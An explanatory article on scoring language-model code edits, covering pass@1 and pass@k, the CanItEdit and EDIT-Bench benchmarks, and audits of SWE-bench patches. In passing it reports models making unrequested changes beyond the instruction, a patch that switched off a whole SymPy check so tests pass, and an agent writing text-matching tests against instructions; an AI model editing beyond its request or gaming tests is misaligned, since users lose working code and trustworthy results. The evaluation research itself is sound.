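# Scoring code edits by pass@1 and excess code: what each measure captures and where it misleads

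## The editing task and the benchmark behind the two scores

An instructed code edit is a change a language model makes to existing code in response to a plain-language request, such as "fix this function" or "make the report sort by date". According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), people now routinely ask models to edit existing code instead of writing code from scratch. In *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) list instructed editing alongside autocomplete and chat as a prominent way to work with a coding assistant. In instructed editing, the developer highlights some code, types a request, and receives a changed version.

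Such an edit may not work, or it may work but include changes that nobody asked for. The usual score for whether it works is pass@1, the share of attempts that pass a set of tests. The best-known score for unrequested changes is ExcessCode, which relates the lines that the tests never run to the lines that changed. The CanItEdit benchmark, a fixed set of editing problems for comparing models, reports both scores.

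### What counts as an edit

Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, the paper that introduced CanItEdit, define instructed editing as a function

M(c, I) → c′

where M is the model, c the original code, I the instruction and c′ the modified code.

A model writing code from scratch has no original code that it could change too much. The standard example of this task is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The model receives the first line of a function and a short description, then writes the rest. An average of 7.7 tests per problem determine whether the function works, and all solutions that pass count equally. An edit starts from existing code, which also limits what the model should change, because other parts of the program may call its functions by name or depend on what they return, and colleagues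 already know how it is laid out.

The formula above does not include that constraint, so a model that replaces the whole file with a new one still produces a valid c′, provided the result does what the instruction says. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the new file must make the requested changes "while preserving the functionality and structure of unchanged portions". A needless rewrite fails the task under that definition, but under CanItEdit's it is a separate fault that needs its own score.

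Two other tasks resemble instructed editing. HumanEvalFix, a bug-fixing variant of HumanEval, uses the same request for every problem, so the model has to work out the intended behaviour from the faulty code and its tests. In SWE-bench, a model must resolve a reported issue somewhere in a whole software repository, which involves finding the right files as well as changing them. *SAFEdit* (2026) distinguishes this kind of work from instructed editing, which it defines as making a local change within an existing file, following a concrete instruction.

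Both CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench require the model to return the complete code rather than a list of changes. The model therefore has to copy every line that should stay the same, and its answer doesn't mark which lines it changed. Whoever scores the edit has to identify the changes by comparing the returned code with the original.

### Terms

A *completion* is one answer sampled from a model for one problem. In this task, each completion is an edited version of the code. Sampling involves chance, so the same model can give different completions for the same request.

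A *hidden test suite* is a set of small programs, not shown to the model, that run the edited code on chosen inputs and check the results.

A *diff* compares two versions of a file line by line and lists the lines removed and added. One CanItEdit task is to change a class that represents the four rotations of a square so that it represents eight. In the diff, the change from `return 4` to `return 8` appears as one line removed and one added.

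*Line coverage* is the share of executable lines that run at least once during the tests. Cassano and colleagues measure it with Coverage.py, a standard Python tool. Coverage.py records which lines run, uses the compiled file to identify which lines could have run (leaving out descriptive text such as docstrings), and reports the difference as missed lines. If a file has 20 executable lines and the tests miss 4, its line coverage is 80%.

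### CanItEdit

Cassano and colleagues released CanItEdit as a preprint in December 2023 and published it at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. It contains 105 hand-written Python tasks. Each has the code before the edit, a reference version after it, two instructions and a hidden test suite. The programs are short, averaging 42.5 lines before the edit and 49.8 after. About a fifth use external libraries such as NumPy or Pandas.

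The tasks fall into three groups of 35, following a classification of software maintenance that goes back to 1976:

- *Corrective* edits fix errors. One task supplies a sudoku solver that checks rows and columns but ignores the nine 3×3 squares, and asks for the missing check.
- *Adaptive* edits meet new requirements. One asks for a tic-tac-toe strategy that beats an existing one. The instruction forbids changes to the class that runs the game, and the tests check that this class is still intact.
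- *Perfective* edits improve existing features. One turns a single message-handling function into a small hierarchy of classes. This is the largest relative change in the benchmark.

The size of a diff does not by itself measure excess. In the message-handling task, the instruction calls for replacing almost everything, so a small diff would mean the model had not done the work.

Every task comes with a *descriptive* instruction, which spells out the change in detail, and a *lazy* one, which gives the minimum. For the rotation class, the descriptive version lists all the old and new angles in degrees, while the lazy version just says to make the C4 class represent the C8 group. Both should lead to equivalent code, and the same tests apply to both. Counting each instruction separately, the benchmark has 210 problems. Across the models that Cassano and colleagues tried, pass@1 was on average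 8.68 percentage points higher with the descriptive instructions.

The lazy instructions are closer to how people write. In a public collection of one million chatbot conversations from 2023, Cassano and colleagues found 4,188 that contained code, of which 831 included a request to edit it. They read a sample of these requests, and almost all were lazy. A short instruction also makes excess code harder to define, because it specifies less of what the user wanted.

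Eight experienced Python programmers wrote the tasks, one of them acting as lead. For each task the author first drafted a short description for the lead to review, then wrote the original code and the tests, and only after that the reference solution and the two instructions. The whole team reviewed the problems in weekly meetings. When a problem was finished, the lead generated some model answers to it, to see whether they passed and failed for sensible reasons. An automated check then enforced three conditions:

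1. The original code fails at least one test.
2. The reference edit passes all of them.
3. The tests run every line of the code, which means 100% line coverage.

The first condition prevents a model from scoring by returning the code unchanged, and the second shows that the problem has a solution. The coverage condition applies only to code that the benchmark's authors wrote, so a model's completion can contain lines that no test runs. ExcessCode depends on this possibility.

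CanItEdit is old and small for a code benchmark, but it has few alternatives. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) surveyed more than 150 code benchmarks and found only two that combine human-written editing instructions with tests: CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench. They also found that CanItEdit covers a narrow range of work. Algorithm problems make up 68.6% of its tasks, against 18% of the real activity in their comparison data, and it has no web frontend or backend tasks. Chi and colleagues also object to the instructions, because the requests they collected from nearly 500 developers were messier than anything an annotator would write. Some users just pasted in an error message. A CanItEdit score is therefore stronger evidence about tidy requests on short, self-contained Python programs than about daily work in a large codebase.

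### A running example

The rest of the discussion uses one problem that is much smaller than a real CanItEdit task. The original code is a five-line function that averages a list of prices:

```python
def average(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    return total / len(prices)
```

If the list is empty, the last line divides by zero and the program stops with an error. The instruction is "Return 0 for an empty list." The two tests in the hidden suite check that `average([2, 4])` gives 3 and that `average([])` gives 0.

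Completion A adds the two lines that the instruction calls for and leaves the rest alone:

```python
def average(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    return total / len(prices)
```

Completion B adds the same two lines, and in front of them a two-line type check that nobody requested:

```python
def average(prices):
    if not isinstance(prices, list):
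        raise TypeError("prices must be a list")
    if not prices:
        return 0
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    return total / len(prices)
```

Completion C replaces the whole body of the function with three new lines:

```python
def average(prices):
    count = len(prices)
    result = sum(prices) / count if count else 0
    return result
```

Completion D has the same shape as A but returns the wrong value:

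```python
def average(prices):
    if not prices:
        return None
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        total += p
    return total / len(prices)
```

The problem meets all three of CanItEdit's conditions with A as the reference edit. The original fails the empty-list test, A passes both tests, and together the two tests run all seven of A's lines.

Cassano and colleagues sample 20 completions for each problem, and *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025), which reran the benchmark on other models, kept that number. Suppose that a model's 20 completions for this problem turn out as follows:

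| Completion | Lines removed | Lines added | Passes both tests | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the two lines needed | 0 | 2 | yes | 8 |
| B: adds a type check | 0 | 4 | yes | 6 |
| C: rewrites the body | 4 | 3 | yes | 2 |
| D: returns `None` | 0 | 2 | no | 4 |

Sixteen of the 20 pass. That count would be the same whether all sixteen were copies of A or of B, but the difference matters to anyone who uses the function. The original code can average a tuple, Python's unchangeable version of a list. B stops with an error when given a tuple, and neither test covers that case.

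Real models can add far more than two lines. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a function with a one-line bug. The model deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and the handling of missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Cassano and colleagues earlier asked a small model of their own to change the order in which a `flatten` method reads a table of numbers. The model made the change correctly but also added an `unflatten` method that the instruction had not mentioned.

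A score based only on the size of the change would have the opposite problem, because it would ignore whether the code is correct. A and D each add two lines and remove none, so they would score the same even though D is wrong. A model that returned the original code unchanged would get the best score.

C passes and adds no unrequested feature, but a reviewer has to reread the whole function to check that it still computes an average. Whether C counts as excess depends on whether "excess" means code that does something unneeded or any line that did not have to change, and the measures in use differ on this.

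Blending correctness and excess into a single figure doesn't help much either. Suppose another model's 20 completions are 12 of A, 2 of C and 6 of D. It fails more often than the model in the table, 6 times against 4, but it never adds the type check. A team whose own tests would catch the `None` might well prefer it. Someone who pastes the result straight into a working program would probably accept the extra check in exchange for fewer failures. Whoever designs a blended score has to choose between these preferences in advance when weighting each fault, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which one they favored.

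## pass@1: what it estimates and how it is calculated

pass@1 is a probability. For a single problem, it is the chance that one completion, sampled from the model under given settings, passes every test in the hidden suite. For a benchmark, it is the average of these chances over all the problems.

Evaluators estimate the chance by sampling n completions for a problem, running the tests on each one, and dividing the number that pass, c, by n. In the running example, 16 of the 20 completions pass, so the estimate is 0.80. The benchmark score is the unweighted mean of these estimates across all problems.

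CanItEdit has 105 tasks, so 20 completions per task make 2,100 for each type of instruction. Cassano and colleagues report a pass@1 of 63.33% for GPT-4 with descriptive instructions, which means that 1,330 of its 2,100 edits passed. They took the number 20 from *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of code generation in many programming languages, where pass@1 seemed to settle at around 20 samples per problem.

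The average can hide large differences between problems. A model that solves half the problems every time and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5, and more attempts would not raise its success rate. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 0.5, but two attempts per problem would raise its success rate to 0.75.

### Several attempts: pass@k

pass@k measures how much repeated attempts help. It is the probability that at least one of k completions passes every test, averaged over problems.

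The most direct way to estimate it is to sample exactly k completions per problem and record whether any of them passes, but the result then depends heavily on luck. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex, uses a steadier method. The researchers sampled more completions than they needed (200 per problem, for k up to 100) and calculated

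```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

for each problem. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The denominator counts all the groups of k completions that one could pick from the n, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that a randomly picked group has no passing completion in it. When k is 1, the formula reduces to c/n. When there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a pass and the estimate is 1.

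The 20 completions in the running example form 190 pairs. The four copies of D, the completion that returns `None`, form six pairs in which both fail. So pass@2 is 1 − 6/190 = 0.968.

The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which here gives 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, makes failure look more likely than it is. It assumes each completion is put back before the next is drawn, so a "pair" can be the same copy of D drawn twice, which isn't a second attempt.

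The Codex formula is correct on average, even though the shortcut gives the true pass@2 of 0.96 here if the model's true chance is 0.8. The evaluator doesn't know the true chance, and another 20 completions from that model might include 14 passes, or 18. Averaged over all the counts that could occur, the Codex formula gives 0.96 and the shortcut gives 0.952.

The Codex paper proves that its formula is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any n and k. Let p be the true chance of passing. The count c then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and the average of C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) over all possible counts i is

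```
Σ [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = Σ C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = (1−p)^k · Σ C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−k−i)
  = (1−p)^k
```

with i running from 0 to n−k. The step to the second line uses the identity C(n, i) · C(n−i, k) = C(n, k) · C(n−k, i). The sum in the third line equals 1, because it adds up the probabilities of everything that could happen in n−k tosses. What remains, (1−p)^k, is the chance that k independent attempts all fail.

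The shortcut's error shrinks as n grows, but the Codex researchers found that some remained even when n was more than five times k. A team that samples more can therefore report a higher pass@k for the same model.

In the formula, n must also count separate completions. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns against setting n to the number of tests run on a single submission. That mistake gives a pass@5 of 0.976 to a submission that passes 4 of its 10 tests and 1.000 to one that passes 2 of 5, although neither passes its whole suite.

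pass@1 and pass@k can rank models differently. Cassano and colleagues ran part of CanItEdit again with 100 completions per problem and more randomness in the sampling. With descriptive instructions, GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 63.67%, against 54.36% for EditCoder-33b, a model they had trained on code edits. On pass@100, EditCoder was ahead by 81.90% to 80.00%. Since n and k were both 100, those figures are simply the shares of problems solved at least once: 86 of the 105 for EditCoder and 84 for GPT-4. A lead of two problems means little, but EditCoder had made up a gap of nine percentage points.

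Extra attempts help less when a model's failures are concentrated on the same problems. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) reports a pass@1 of 0.85 and a pass@3 of 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7. If each attempt had an 85% chance of success on every problem, three attempts would solve more than 99% of the problems. The model's failures must therefore cluster on problems it almost never solves.

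A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which completion works. The Codex researchers compared ways of choosing a completion from Codex-S, a version with extra training on self-contained functions. A single completion solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems. When they generated 100 completions per problem and used the tests to choose one, the chosen completions solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the completion the model gave the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or fragment of code), the result was 44.5%. A developer without tests is much closer to the last case, and pass@1 is the more realistic score for one who takes the first answer.

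### Different scores under similar names

Papers calculate "pass@1" in several ways, and some coding leaderboards publish a pass rate that allows a retry. The scores describe different users:

| Score | Value for the running problem | User it describes |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy completion | 0 or 1, the same on every run | Someone whose tool always gives the model's top-ranked output |
| One sampled completion | 1 with a chance of about 0.8, otherwise 0 | A developer who asks once and uses the answer |
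| Mean of many sampled completions | 0.80 | The same developer, over many requests |
| Result after a retry | Depends on how often the model corrects D | A developer who runs the tests, reports the errors and asks again |

In greedy decoding, the model outputs the most probable token at every step, with no random sampling. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports greedy and sampled pass@1 separately but relies mainly on the greedy figures, because training can make a model more confident in tokens it already ranked first. This raises the sampled score, much as reducing the randomness of sampling would, but leaves the greedy output unchanged. In *NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests models on unfamiliar programming libraries, sampled completions passed less often than greedy ones, but the ranking of the test conditions stayed the same.

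*SpecCoder* (2026) samples one completion per problem, on the grounds that developers usually rely on the first solution they get. In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano and colleagues suspected that sampling only one completion inflates scores. Using 200 completions per problem, they measured a pass@1 of 15.5% for the model InCoder on a set of basic Python problems. InCoder's developers had reported 19.4% from one completion per problem. Cassano and colleagues argued that a problem can only score 0% or 100% from a single completion, and that 200 completions rarely all pass.

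A single randomly sampled completion estimates the same quantity as many samples do, but with more noise, so that argument doesn't apply to it. A problem with a 90% chance of success will score 100% nine times out of ten and 0% otherwise, which averages 90%. A greedy completion, however, can differ systematically. If it were A in the running example, the problem would score 1 on every run instead of 0.80. The two InCoder evaluations used different prompts, which could also explain the gap.

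A comparison can mix single-run and averaged estimates. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) scores direct code generation from a single run but averages three runs when the model first receives a written plan. The score for direct generation is therefore more affected by chance.

Retries change the score much more. *Dr. Boot* (2025) calculates pass@1 for models that get one chance to repair a completion if it fails the example tests. The polyglot benchmark from Aider (2024), a coding assistant, has 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails an exercise gets the unit test results and tries again, and the main score is the pass rate after this second attempt.

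On Aider's leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 (at high reasoning effort) solved 36.9% of the exercises on the first attempt and 79.6% after the second. A March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more on the first attempt (40.9%) but fewer after the second (72.9%). The better choice between them depends on whether the user needs the edit to be right the first time or has a tool that runs the tests and feeds back the errors.

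Aider's second figure includes exercises the model solved after seeing its first attempt fail, whereas pass@2 assumes independent attempts. With o3's first-attempt rate of 36.9%, two independent attempts could solve at most 1 − 0.631² = 60.2% of the exercises on average, and fewer if some are harder than others. Much of o3's improvement to 79.6% must therefore come from the feedback it saw after failing. A user whose tests are less thorough than the benchmark's can't count on the same gain.

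### Failures of format

A model can also work out the right change and still fail because of how it writes its answer. If the benchmark requires a complete file and the model returns only the changed function, the rest of the program is missing and the tests fail. Other benchmarks use a list of changes, which a script applies to the original. Aider's *Code editing leaderboard*, which preceded the polyglot one, requires all the changes to apply without human help.

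The effect can be large. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write its edits in different formats and tested each version on CanItEdit:

| Output format | pass@1 on CanItEdit |
|---|---|
| Complete edited code | 53.17% |
| Diff that locates changes by quoting nearby code | 47.19% |
| Standard diff, with line numbers and context | 17.33% |
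| Minimal diff, with line numbers only | 7.60% |

The models often got the line numbers wrong. When the researchers numbered the lines of the original code in the prompt, the minimal diff's score rose to 23.93%, still less than half the score for complete code. A format that rewrites whole functions, combined with the option of returning the full file when that is shorter, reached 52.67%. Most of the loss therefore came from the particular formats, and a low score on a diff-based benchmark may be weak evidence that a model misunderstood the edit.

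Quoting nearby code can also fail, because the quoted text may occur more than once in the file. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) took edits already known to be correct, wrote them as search-and-replace instructions, and applied them automatically. Depending on the dataset, only 81% to 94% produced the right file. In all 11 failures, the search text matched several places.

The pass rate also depends on how strict the script is about format. In a post on OpenAI's o1 models, Aider (2024) called its own tool "extremely permissive" about near-misses, yet o1-preview and o1-mini still had trouble with its formats. Aider therefore publishes the share of correctly formatted answers next to the pass rate. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 16.4% of the polyglot exercises when it returned whole files, with 99.6% of cases well formed. When it returned diffs, it solved 8.0%, with 71.6% well formed. The diff run used a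 different hosting provider, so format may not explain the whole difference.

Counting format errors as failures is reasonable for someone choosing a model for a particular tool, since an edit the tool cannot apply is useless there. Someone comparing models' programming ability also needs the format error rate, or scores from runs that all used the same format.

### What pass@1 leaves out

pass@1 gives no partial credit. D averages `[2, 4]` correctly and fails only on the empty list, but it scores 0, the same as a completion that doesn't run at all. *SpecCoder* also reports the average share of tests passed, which would give D half a point and raise the score for the running problem from 0.80 to 0.90.

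However, partial credit is a poor fit for editing because the original code often passes some of the tests already. The unedited `average` function also passes one test out of two, so a model that changed nothing would score 0.5. The two measures can differ widely on real projects. In a pilot by Jiang and colleagues, a coding agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but fully resolved only one of five tasks. Five tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that partial credit can be high even when most of the edits are unfinished.

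pass@1 also gives A, B and C equal credit, and it does so by design. Before Codex, researchers commonly scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. The Codex researchers objected that many different programs can do the same job, and they found that correct and incorrect solutions often had similar similarity scores. Running the tests solved this problem, because any program that behaves correctly passes, however it looks.

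When the task is an edit, the tests run only the new version, so pass@1 doesn't take the original code into account. Generating several completions and keeping one that passes doesn't filter out needless changes either, since eight of the 16 passing completions in the running example are B or C.

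## What passing the tests shows about an edit

Passing the tests is good evidence that the model made the requested change, weaker evidence that the code still does everything else it did before, and almost no evidence that the model left the rest of the file untouched.

In the running example, the check that `average([])` gives 0 fails on the original code and passes on completion A. In SWE-bench's terms, it is a *fail-to-pass* test, and it directly tests the requested change. The check that `average([2, 4])` gives 3 is a *pass-to-pass* test. It already passes on the original code, so a failure after the edit would mean the model had broken something.

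However, each test tries only one input. A completion that returned the median instead of the mean would pass, because the median of 2 and 4 is also 3. Full line coverage wouldn't expose the mistake, since the faulty line runs and gives the right number for that input. Completion C passes and looks equivalent to the original, but it can return a slightly different average in Python 3.12 and later, where the built-in `sum` adds decimal fractions more accurately than a loop does.

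Passing the tests doesn't show that an edit left the rest of the file untouched, because tests check the code's results rather than its text. Renaming a variable or rewriting a comment doesn't change the results. A test can check that one particular part of the original is preserved, as in CanItEdit's tic-tac-toe task, but whoever writes the test has to foresee which part a model might change.

A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an edit counts as correct. A hidden test suite is an imperfect oracle because it can accept wrong edits and reject correct ones.

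### How thin tests inflate scores

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured how many wrong programs pass a small test suite. By their count, HumanEval had an average of 9.6 tests per problem, which their tool, EvalPlus, raised to 764.1.

EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution to generate difficult inputs. It then creates many variations of these inputs automatically, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. It then runs the model's code and the reference solution on every input and compares the results.

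One HumanEval function has to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them but then converted them to a set, a Python type that doesn't keep its elements in order. The code passed because the elements still came out in the right order on HumanEval's few inputs, but they came out in the wrong order when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

Expanding HumanEval's tests lowered pass@k by as much as 19.3% to 28.9% across 26 models, depending on k. It also changed the ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the expanded ones. Having too few tests can therefore mislead readers even about which model is better. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

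More tests help only where it is clear what the code should do. Liu and colleagues had to write down which inputs each function must accept so that they could discard the rest. Nobody has done this for `average`. Completion B rejects tuples, which does no harm if the program only passes lists to `average`, but breaks the program if some other function passes it a tuple. Neither the instruction nor more tests with lists would show which is the case.

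### Tests for requests from real users

EDIT-Bench shows how hard it is to write tests for requests that come from daily work. Chi and colleagues gathered the requests through a VS Code extension that edits code according to users' instructions. They collected 2,672 edits that 458 users had accepted and kept those in Python or JavaScript, just over 1,700. After they removed near-duplicates and trivial or purely stylistic requests, about 470 remained, and they managed to build working tests for 109. The released core set has 108 problems, and translating them so that each exists in English, Russian, Chinese, Polish and Spanish brings the total to 540.

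Five experienced programmers wrote the tests, and a second member of the team reviewed each set. The programmers used the highlighted code and cursor position to work out what the user wanted, and dropped a problem if it was still too ambiguous. The tests were meant to accept any reasonable implementation. The team had first tried a coding agent, but it often wrote tests that just searched the source code for particular text, even when told not to.

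The benchmark's scores are lower than many on older coding benchmarks. In January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 led Chi and colleagues' leaderboard with a pass@1 of 64.81% on the full set and 66.67% on the core problems, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 59.81% on the full set. The 2026 conference version of the paper lists 545 problems and three of 40 models above 60%, up from 540 problems and one such model in the 2025 preprint. All these scores come from one completion per problem, with as little randomness as each model allowed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current ones would do.

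### An audit of both benchmarks

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur measured how much of the code the tests in CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench run. They ran every suite in an isolated environment and recorded which lines ran, using Coverage.py for Python and a similar tool for JavaScript. EDIT-Bench has no reference edits, so they took a model that had already passed all of a problem's tests and had it generate answers until one passed again. This gave them solutions to 93 of the 108 core problems, of which 91 ran successfully.

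| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per problem, median (mean) | 13 (14.7) | 4 (4.7) |
| Line coverage of the whole file, median (mean) | 100% (99.8%) | 40.0% (48.7%) |
| Line coverage of the edited lines, median (mean) | Not reported separately | 85.7% (64.9%) |

Fourteen EDIT-Bench problems have only one test. For 11, the tests run none of the edited lines at all.

EDIT-Bench's low whole-file coverage matters because the model has to return the whole file. According to Chi and colleagues, the median user highlighted 138 tokens in a file that was typically about 4,500 tokens long, so most of the model's output should be an exact copy. In a typical problem, the tests leave more than half of the executable lines unrun, and a model could damage any of those lines without failing. The coverage figures are imperfect because they describe answers that models wrote, and any unrequested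 code in those answers would lower the coverage.

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur looked more closely at the 39 problems where the tests ran less than 75% of the edited lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the instruction, the original code and the tests, and asked whether the tests would detect an unwanted change made alongside the right edit. Claude judged that 23 of the 39 suites (59%) would not. That percentage applies only to the suites with low coverage, not to the whole benchmark. Planting unwanted changes in the code and running the tests would give firmer evidence than a model's judgement.

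Low coverage was usually a side effect of how the tests worked. In 16 of the 39 problems, the tests inspected the text or structure of the code without running it. In 14 they checked only the final outcome, and in five they replaced much of the program with stand-ins. Claude judged the remaining four suites inadequate, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur confirmed this by hand. In one of these suites, the test that should have run the edited function never ran because a later test with the same name overwrote it. In another, the original broken code could still appear to pass.

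An edit can pass the tests even if it changes code that the instruction didn't mention. In one problem, the instruction asks for Dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests build the network and count its Dropout layers. A model could add these layers correctly and also change the kernel sizes of the convolutional layers, which set how large a patch of the image each filter examines. The edit would still pass because the Dropout count would be right, but the user would be training a different network from the one they asked for.

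Higher coverage alone might not catch this. The tests have to build the network to count its layers, and building it usually runs the lines that set the kernel sizes. The suite lacks a test that compares those sizes with the original ones.

CanItEdit's tests are a better check on existing behaviour, because they run almost every line of the reference edit. If a model damages a line it should have copied, some test will probably run that line, though it may not check the result. Unrequested lines that the model adds may never run, and ExcessCode counts the ones that don't.

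### Correct edits that fail

Faulty tests can also reject good work. All 40 models in the EDIT-Bench study failed the same 15 core problems. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur read the 12 best models' answers to each of these problems, compared them with the instruction and the tests, and traced 11 of the 15 failures to faults in the benchmark.

One test suite wrongly requires the edited function to accept that 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² equals 5, when the sum is 7. Seven of the 12 models wrote functions that correctly returned `False`, and they failed. Another suite checks the source code for the exact text `traceback.format_exc()`. One model's edit failed that check because it recorded the same error details with `exc_info=True`, the method that Python recommends. Chi and colleagues had tried to avoid this kind of text matching by having people write the tests.

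Some problems were impossible to pass for technical reasons. In one, the test environment leaves out a file the program needs. In another, the tests install stand-ins for missing libraries only after loading those libraries has failed.

Ambiguous instructions also caused failures. One request in Chinese used a word that can mean either "functionality" or "a function". All 12 models added the functionality to the existing loop, but the tests required a new function.

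In the other four problems, the tests were fair. One request was to add a method called `save_table`, but five of the 12 models also removed the existing `print_table` method. Tests can catch this kind of unrequested change because it takes away something the program could do before.

The faults make EDIT-Bench look harder than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72 of the 108 core problems, or 66.67%. Without the 11 faulty ones, it would score 72 out of 97, or 74.2%. The ranking would stay the same, since every model failed all 11. These faults don't show that most failures on EDIT-Bench are caused by faults in the benchmark. We would expect to find broken tests among problems that no model solved, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur did not examine failures on the other problems in the same way.

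*SAFEdit*, a paper on a system in which separate AI agents plan, write and test an edit, reports similar faults and excludes 40 tasks from the full set because of malformed tests, missing software or results that varied between runs. On the remaining 445 tasks, the system succeeded 68.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 64.8% of the time, but SAFEdit could revise each edit up to three times after seeing the results of the benchmark's own tests. These revisions added 17.4 percentage points, so its first attempts succeeded only about 51% of the time. A pass after such feedback is also weaker evidence that the edit is right, because the system can adjust its code until it satisfies those particular tests.

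### Passing patches that behave differently

On larger tasks, researchers can compare a model's work with what the project's developers did. Each SWE-bench task comes from a real issue that developers have already fixed. When a model submits a patch (a set of changes to the project), the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, tested 877 passing patches from three AI coding tools. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that professional developers had screened for unfair tests and vague descriptions. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the project developers' fix passed, and the tools' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

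A benchmark can fix that problem by running more of the tests it already has. To find errors that no existing test would catch, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which shows a language model the generated patch and the developers' fix and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with both patches and discards unreliable tests. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

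One of them concerned SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. Under a certain setting, SymPy misclassified ordinary coordinates as imaginary and raised an error instead of creating the point. The developers corrected the way the code recognises imaginary numbers. The generated patch instead turned off the whole check under that setting. The error disappeared and the patch passed the tests, but SymPy would now accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

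A difference from the developers' fix isn't always a mistake, so Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be correct. For the other 51 they could not decide, because the issue had never specified the behaviour in question. The wrong patches fell into four groups:

| Fault | Patches | What a user would wrongly conclude from the pass |
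|---|---|---|
| Fixed the issue but broke other behaviour | 11 | Existing behaviour survived |
| Fixed only some of the cases in the issue | 6 | The model made the requested change |
| Added an unnecessary change that altered behaviour | 3 | The model changed nothing else |
| Contained a plain programming error | 2 | The code works |

Half of the 22 would have passed even if the benchmark had run every test the developers had written. One of the three unnecessary changes was a second copy of a line that adds an item to a list. The patch fixed the intended bug, but the list now contained duplicates.

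Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the developers' patches because the model added or changed behaviour that the developers had left alone, while only four differed because they lacked a change the developers had made. Some of the additions were extra safety checks, like the type check in B, and may have been harmless. Still, extra changes accounted for eight of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong.

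Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by roughly six percentage points. The true share could well be higher, because they counted none of the undecided patches as wrong and did not inspect patches where PatchDiff found no difference.

Errors of this size can change a leaderboard. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. In one task, a function that fits curves to data had to handle missing values. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch handled that case but failed with an error when only an x value was missing.

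Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the scoring program, which uses the tests' printed output to determine which ones passed. It failed to match a test's name to its result when the two appeared on separate lines. The new tests and a repaired scoring program exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes on two versions of SWE-bench. The corrections affected 24.4% of the leaderboard entries on SWE-bench Verified and 40.9% on the smaller SWE-bench Lite.

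### What maintainers would accept

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be one the project's developers would reject. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study of this by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, or proposed changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

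Maintainers don't always agree, so whether a patch is accepted can depend on who reviews it. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed. The models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, or 34.9 points lower without the adjustment. METR's error margins leave out the considerable uncertainty in the baseline, which rests on only 47 patches. However, the gap appeared in all three projects. METR found signs that the gap was growing over time, but these largely disappeared when it looked only at models that had led the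 field when they came out.

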